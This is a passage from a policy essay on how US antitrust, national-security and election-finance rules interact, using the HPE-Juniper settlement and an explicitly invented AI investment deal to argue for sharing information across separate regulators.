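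The department dismissed two of Slater's deputies, Roger Alford and William Rinner, in July 2025. Alford (2025), in *The Rule of Law Versus the Rule of Lobbyists*, accused Mizelle and Woodward of having "perverted justice", but said he had no reason to think the White House was involved. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ ‘Perverted Justice’ in HPE Deal, Dismissed Official Says* reported that the department called his remarks the "delusional musings of a disgruntled ex" and said it had settled on the merits, including the intelligence agencies' concerns.

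| Subject | Established | Alleged or untested |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | HPE's advisers met officials at the Justice Department, the CIA and the Pentagon | The lobbyists earned million-dollar success fees |
| Pressure on Slater | Slater's division rejected HPE's terms | Davis threatened to destroy her job, according to Alford's account of what she told him |
| Settlement | Department leaders overrode the division's staff | They did so to favour political friends |
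| Security | Intelligence officials supported the merger | The merger will weaken Huawei |
| Dismissals | The department dismissed Alford and Rinner, citing insubordination | It was punishing them for opposing the settlement |

Slater left in February 2026, four months before Woodward took over the division he had overruled.

### What the judge could and could not do

The Tunney Act of 1974 requires a federal judge to decide whether a settlement of a government antitrust case is in the public interest. Congress passed the Act after the Nixon administration settled a merger case against the conglomerate ITT, amid accusations that ITT had offered to help pay for the 1972 Republican convention. The Act therefore requires companies to disclose their contacts with officials about a settlement, except those between their lawyers in the case and the Justice Department.

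Twelve states and the District of Columbia joined the review and spent almost three months questioning witnesses and collecting documents. Judge Casey Pitts found that HPE should have disclosed its contacts with security officials. HPE's July 2025 filing mentioned national security, which Fortune (2025) noted and another outlet denied, but it omitted those meetings. The department had also broken the rules by telling the public that its only alternative was a trial, when it had considered several other remedies.

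Pitts approved the settlement anyway on August 12, 2026. He saw "little doubt" that the merger might lessen competition, but he could not block it himself. If he rejected the settlement, the department might lose at trial or drop the case, and the public would get nothing. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement in Response to Court Approval*, the California Attorney General's Office says the administration had threatened to drop the case, but the order describes dropping it only as a possibility.

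Pitts did not weigh the Huawei argument either. He found no evidence in the record of any effect on the general public apart from the effects on competition and the states' complaints about backroom dealing. So no court tested the argument that reportedly led to the settlement.

Lawyers disagree about what the ruling means for the Act. Experts quoted in Daily Journal's *HPE-Juniper ruling raises questions about future of Tunney Act* (2026) asked whether it had left the Act without force, while Ghosh, in *HPE-Juniper Settlement Teaches Key Tunney Act Lessons*, lists the Act's continued viability among the lessons. The Act worked well as a disclosure law once the states intervened, but it did not slow or stop HPE's purchase of Juniper, partly because HPE had completed the deal in July 2025, 13 months before the ruling.

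### Rules that already connect the three

Antitrust law mostly does not apply to lobbying. In *Noerr* (1961), railroads had run a publicity campaign, partly through groups that looked independent, to persuade Pennsylvania's governor to veto a bill that would have helped truckers. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act did not apply to the campaign, even if the railroads wanted only to harm their competitors. *Pennington* (1965) extended this protection to lobbying of executive officials. In 1991 the Court refused to make an exception for companies that conspire with officials, leaving corruption to be handled under other laws.

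The Noerr-Pennington doctrine does not protect a sham, such as a baseless lawsuit that a company files only to burden a competitor. It protects companies' requests to the government, but not everything they do to support those requests. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, D.C. who had jointly refused to take court-appointed cases until the city paid them more. AI developers may therefore lobby Congress together for a slowdown, but a joint refusal to train models until Congress acts would not have the same protection.

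The doctrine protected HPE's lobbying from antitrust claims, but not the merger itself. Pitts noted that the states could still sue to undo it. They have a precedent from 1990, when the Supreme Court let California seek the break-up of a supermarket merger that the FTC had already approved with conditions.

A second rule bars federal contractors from making political contributions while they negotiate or perform a contract. The ban includes contributions to super PACs, and in 2017 a construction company paid a $34,000 penalty for giving $200,000 to one. But the rule does not cover personal contributions by a corporate contractor's executives and shareholders, so OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife could fund the Leading the Future super PACs even though OpenAI works for the Pentagon. A parent company may also contribute if a separate subsidiary holds the contract, a position the FEC accepted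 after Chevron gave $2.5 million to a super PAC in 2012.

Exempting employees makes sense because federal contractors employ millions of people who have their own political views. The case is weaker for a founder whose fortune depends on the contract. Securities regulators already make this distinction for investment advisers. Since 2010, if certain executives give more than a small sum to an official who can influence a public pension fund's choice of adviser, their firm generally cannot charge that fund for two years. Congress could apply a similar rule to the leaders of defence contractors, although courts would be more sceptical if it covered super PACs as well as candidates.

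The third rule bars foreign nationals, including foreign governments and companies, from spending on American elections. An American company with foreign owners may spend if the money comes from its American business and no foreign national takes part in the decision. In 2019 the FEC announced a $550,000 penalty against a Chinese-owned company in California that had given $1.3 million to a super PAC supporting Jeb Bush, because foreign nationals had helped decide on the donations.

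This test can miss unspoken influence, because a manager may know what a large foreign shareholder wants without asking. In 2023 Maine's voters approved a stricter rule barring companies at least 5% owned by a foreign government from spending on the state's elections, but federal courts have blocked it.

### Whether rivalry with China requires national champions

HPE's Huawei argument is part of a wider claim that the United States needs large companies and light regulation to stay ahead of China. The claims about company size and regulation need separate tests, because a country could regulate large companies strictly or small ones lightly.

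In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) criticizes the case for light regulation, arguing that it depends on the assumptions that a lead in AI lasts, that safety rules slow innovation, and that moving faster makes a country more secure.

On the first point, Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Those figures date from 2025, but Raschka's estimate of a three-month lag in December 2026 also suggests that the lead is short, at least for released models. A short lead could still be decisive if AI were rapidly improving itself, and export controls may lengthen it.

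The evidence on innovation supports Abiri less than he suggests. He writes that environmental standards created the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD, but BYD also benefited from years of Chinese subsidies. A 2017 review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato, which he cites, found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness and could encourage cleaner technology. That suggests safety rules need not make companies much less competitive, but it does not show that the rules help them win.

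Abiri's security argument is stronger. If no one screens orders for synthetic DNA or tests models for dangerous capabilities, an American model could help someone make a biological weapon whether or not the United States is ahead of China.

The best reply is that rules binding only American companies leave the United States exposed to foreign models while slowing its defences. If a Chinese open model can already build cyberattacks, American hospitals need better defensive AI quickly. This is a serious objection to long unilateral delays, but not to short tests. A two-week test would take about 15% of a 93-day lead, and less if the developer ran it alongside other work.

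The argument for size has some merit too. Few companies can afford to train frontier models, and a customer abroad may prefer one supplier for everything. But a company can grow large without buying its closest competitor. China's own AI companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, compete with one another. In a 2001 study of Japan, the economists Mariko Sakakibara and Michael Porter found that industries with more intense competition at home did better in world trade.

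Governments have also regretted consolidation. The Pentagon complained in 2022 that its main aerospace and defence contractors had shrunk from 51 in the 1990s to five, leaving it more dependent on each. In 2019 the European Commission blocked a merger of the train makers Siemens and Alstom, although France and Germany wanted a European champion to compete with China's CRRC. The Commission thought Chinese competitors were unlikely to enter Europe's high-speed train market soon. An authority can test such an argument by asking where the foreign rival sells, when it might enter the home market, and whether a narrower deal would work as well.

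### One invented deal and five authorities

Suppose an American cloud company with 35% of its market buys 25% of a frontier developer for $25 billion. A foreign state fund buys another 5% for $5 billion but gets no board seat or access to technical information. The developer holds a $200 million defence contract and a security clearance. As part of the deal, the fund buys $100 million of shares from the developer's executives, who then give $50 million to a super PAC that attacks supporters of strict AI rules.

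The table applies existing US law to these facts.

| Authority | What it sees | What it may share | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department or FTC | The 25% purchase and, if it asks, the computing contract | Merger filings with each other, but not with states unless the companies agree | Investigate and sue, without a presumption of harm |
| Committee on Foreign Investment | The fund's stake, if someone files or officials notice it | Information with other agencies and allies, for security purposes | Nothing while the fund has no special rights |
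| Pentagon | The fund's stake, because cleared contractors report foreign holdings of 5% or more | Security findings within government | Demand safeguards or end the contract |
| FEC | The executives' names, employer and gifts | Donor reports with everyone; investigations stay secret until they close | Nothing, unless the company or the fund supplied or directed the money |
| Congress's lobbying registrars | The bills and agencies that the companies lobby | Registrations and reports with everyone | Refer missing reports to prosecutors |

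The competition agencies would find the deal harder to challenge than one might expect from the percentages. The cloud company and the developer operate at different layers, so the purchase leaves the HHI for cloud computing unchanged. Under the US guidelines, the agencies infer that a supplier has or is approaching monopoly power over an input when its share exceeds 50%, and the cloud company has 35%. If the cloud company also has 10% of the model market and the developer has 20%, the modified index for a passive stake rises by 0.25 × 10 × 20, or 50 points, compared with 400 for a full merger. The fund might not have to notify the agencies, because US rules exempt purely passive stakes of up to 10%, whatever they cost.

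Each law also uses its own measure of foreign ownership. The Pentagon's form covers holdings of 5% or more, while lobbying registrations must name any foreign owner that holds at least 20% or helps direct the lobbying. Election law sets no percentage and depends on who supplied the money and who decided to spend it. A 5% stake can therefore be reported to the Pentagon without appearing in the public record.

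On these facts, no authority could stop the executives' gifts. If the fund paid a fair price for the shares, the money became the executives' own, and they may give it to a super PAC. The gifts would be illegal if the developer reimbursed the executives or the fund told them where to give. An unusually high share price would be a reason to investigate. But the FEC would not see the price, and the officials who saw it would have no duty to look for political gifts.

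None of them could stop the cloud company from gradually becoming a supplier the developer can't do without, or stop legislators from moderating their bills for fear of the super PAC. If the agencies cleared the deal without suing, the Tunney Act would not apply, so nobody would have to publish a list of the meetings that preceded the decision. The public learned about HPE's lobbying only because the department had sued first.

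British law would cover only some of this. The CMA could find that the cloud company's stake gives it material influence, but at exactly 25% the stake would fall just short of the threshold for compulsory notice under the investment-screening law. Executives on the British electoral register could give the same sum, about £37 million, directly to a party. That is more than the party may spend on a general election campaign.

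### Ways to coordinate

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues observe that AI rules are scattered across competition, security and other fields, with no shared account of who is responsible for what. Governments could join these fields more closely in at least four ways.

| Method | Effect on the HPE-Juniper case | Effect on the invented deal | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition assessment of security measures | A published estimate of what American buyers would lose | None, unless officials change a security rule | Agencies treat it as a formality |
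| Joint review | Competition and security officials would have argued in one recorded process | One team would see both investors and the defence contract | Security officials dominate, or trade one decision for another |
| Shared ownership data | Little | Investigators could connect the share sale to the gifts | Officials use the data against critics |
| One body reporting to the legislature | Congress could have learned of the CIA meeting without a lawsuit | A single report would describe the whole deal | Nobody acts on the report |

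Competition assessments have a precedent in nuclear power. From 1970, the Attorney General advised the nuclear regulator on whether each new commercial reactor licence would harm competition, until Congress ended these reviews for new applications in 2005. The Commerce Department could seek similar advice before it issues a chip rule that exempts American companies, or before the government restricts Chinese models. The competition agencies should have a deadline for giving their advice, such as 30 days, and security officials should be free to reject it if they publish a reason. In an emergency, the government could issue the rule first and get the assessment afterwards.

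A joint review would save companies from explaining the same deal several times and let officials see how its parts fit together. But claims about security are hard to question, so officials could too easily dismiss costs to consumers. Britain's experience in 2008 suggests that openness alone doesn't prevent this. Ministers publicly overrode competition concerns to let Lloyds buy the failing bank HBOS, in the name of financial stability. Taxpayers then put about £20 billion into the combined bank. Blocking the purchase might have been worse, and because ministers acted publicly, voters knew who had decided and why.

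Security agencies should therefore give merger authorities written advice that answers specific questions, with a secret annex for the judge if necessary. In HPE's case, the agencies would have had to state in which countries the merger would help and whether selling the American wireless business would remove that benefit. The merger authority would still make its own decision.

Shared ownership data would help authorities most with the hypothetical deal. Britain's public register names people and certain companies that hold more than 25% of a company, so neither investor's shareholding would be large enough to require listing. A register for frontier developers and their main suppliers should cover holdings from 5% and include special rights, large compute contracts and share sales by executives. Election officials could then compare it with donor reports. The United States has been moving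 away from such disclosure. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from a new duty to report their owners to a confidential government database.

The oldest American model for a single reporting body is the Temporary National Economic Committee, which Congress created in 1938 to study the concentration of economic power. It included members of Congress and officials from the Justice Department, the FTC and other agencies, and it published 43 monographs. Little legislation followed, partly because the country was preparing for war. A modern version should be permanent and have the power to demand documents, but not to approve deals or issue licences.

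Such a body could also compare proposed laws. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that scores the text of an AI policy for its emphasis on antitrust, national security, industrial policy, safety and civil rights. Legislators could use the scores to see when a security bill doesn't address competition. But the tool measures only emphasis, so a bill could score well on antitrust and still protect a monopoly.

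### Why separate authorities are a safeguard

Giving one agency all these powers, though it may seem simpler, would leave a company with only one regulator to capture. Carvão and colleagues recall the economist George Stigler's argument that regulated companies tend to capture their regulators, because each company has far more at stake than each voter.

A single agency could also put more pressure on companies. Suppose a developer has $5 billion at stake in a merger, $3 billion in an export licence and $1 billion in a defence contract. An official who controlled all three decisions could threaten the developer with a $9 billion loss, compared with $5 billion for an official who controlled only the merger. Peinert warns that an authoritarian leader may reward loyal companies by approving harmful mergers. A single agency would make such bargains easier because it could also offer licences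 and contracts.

Separate enforcement subjects companies to delays and conflicting demands, and the invented deal shows how much it can leave unaddressed by any authority. Sharing facts while keeping decisions separate would reduce these problems without giving one official all the powers. For example, the law should let the FEC tell the competition agencies about a suspicious gift, but forbid anyone to delay a merger because of which party the companies' executives had supported.

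A president can influence most federal agencies, so they are also less separate than they look. In early 2025 President Trump dismissed two Democratic members of the FTC and one of the FEC. Courts, Congress and the states are more independent. State lawyers exposed what HPE had left out, and judges outside the Pentagon examined its designation of Anthropic.

States can also bring their own cases. In 2026 a group of them sued to block Paramount's $110 billion purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery and won a package of concessions, according to Law360's *States Settle Challenge Of Paramount's Warner Bros. Deal*. But such cases are expensive and risky. The Justice Department told the court that the states might have to post a bond, which can compensate companies if a delay proves unjustified, according to Law360's *DOJ Says States Could Owe Bond In Paramount Merger Case*. A bond on a deal of that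 size could deter any state from suing.

Congress should exempt states from such bonds and let them see federal merger filings under the same duty of secrecy as the federal agencies. Since 2025, Washington and Colorado have required some merging companies to send them copies of their federal filings. If the Justice Department wants to drop a merger case after a judge has rejected its settlement, it should have to give the states 60 days' notice and its evidence so they can take over the case.
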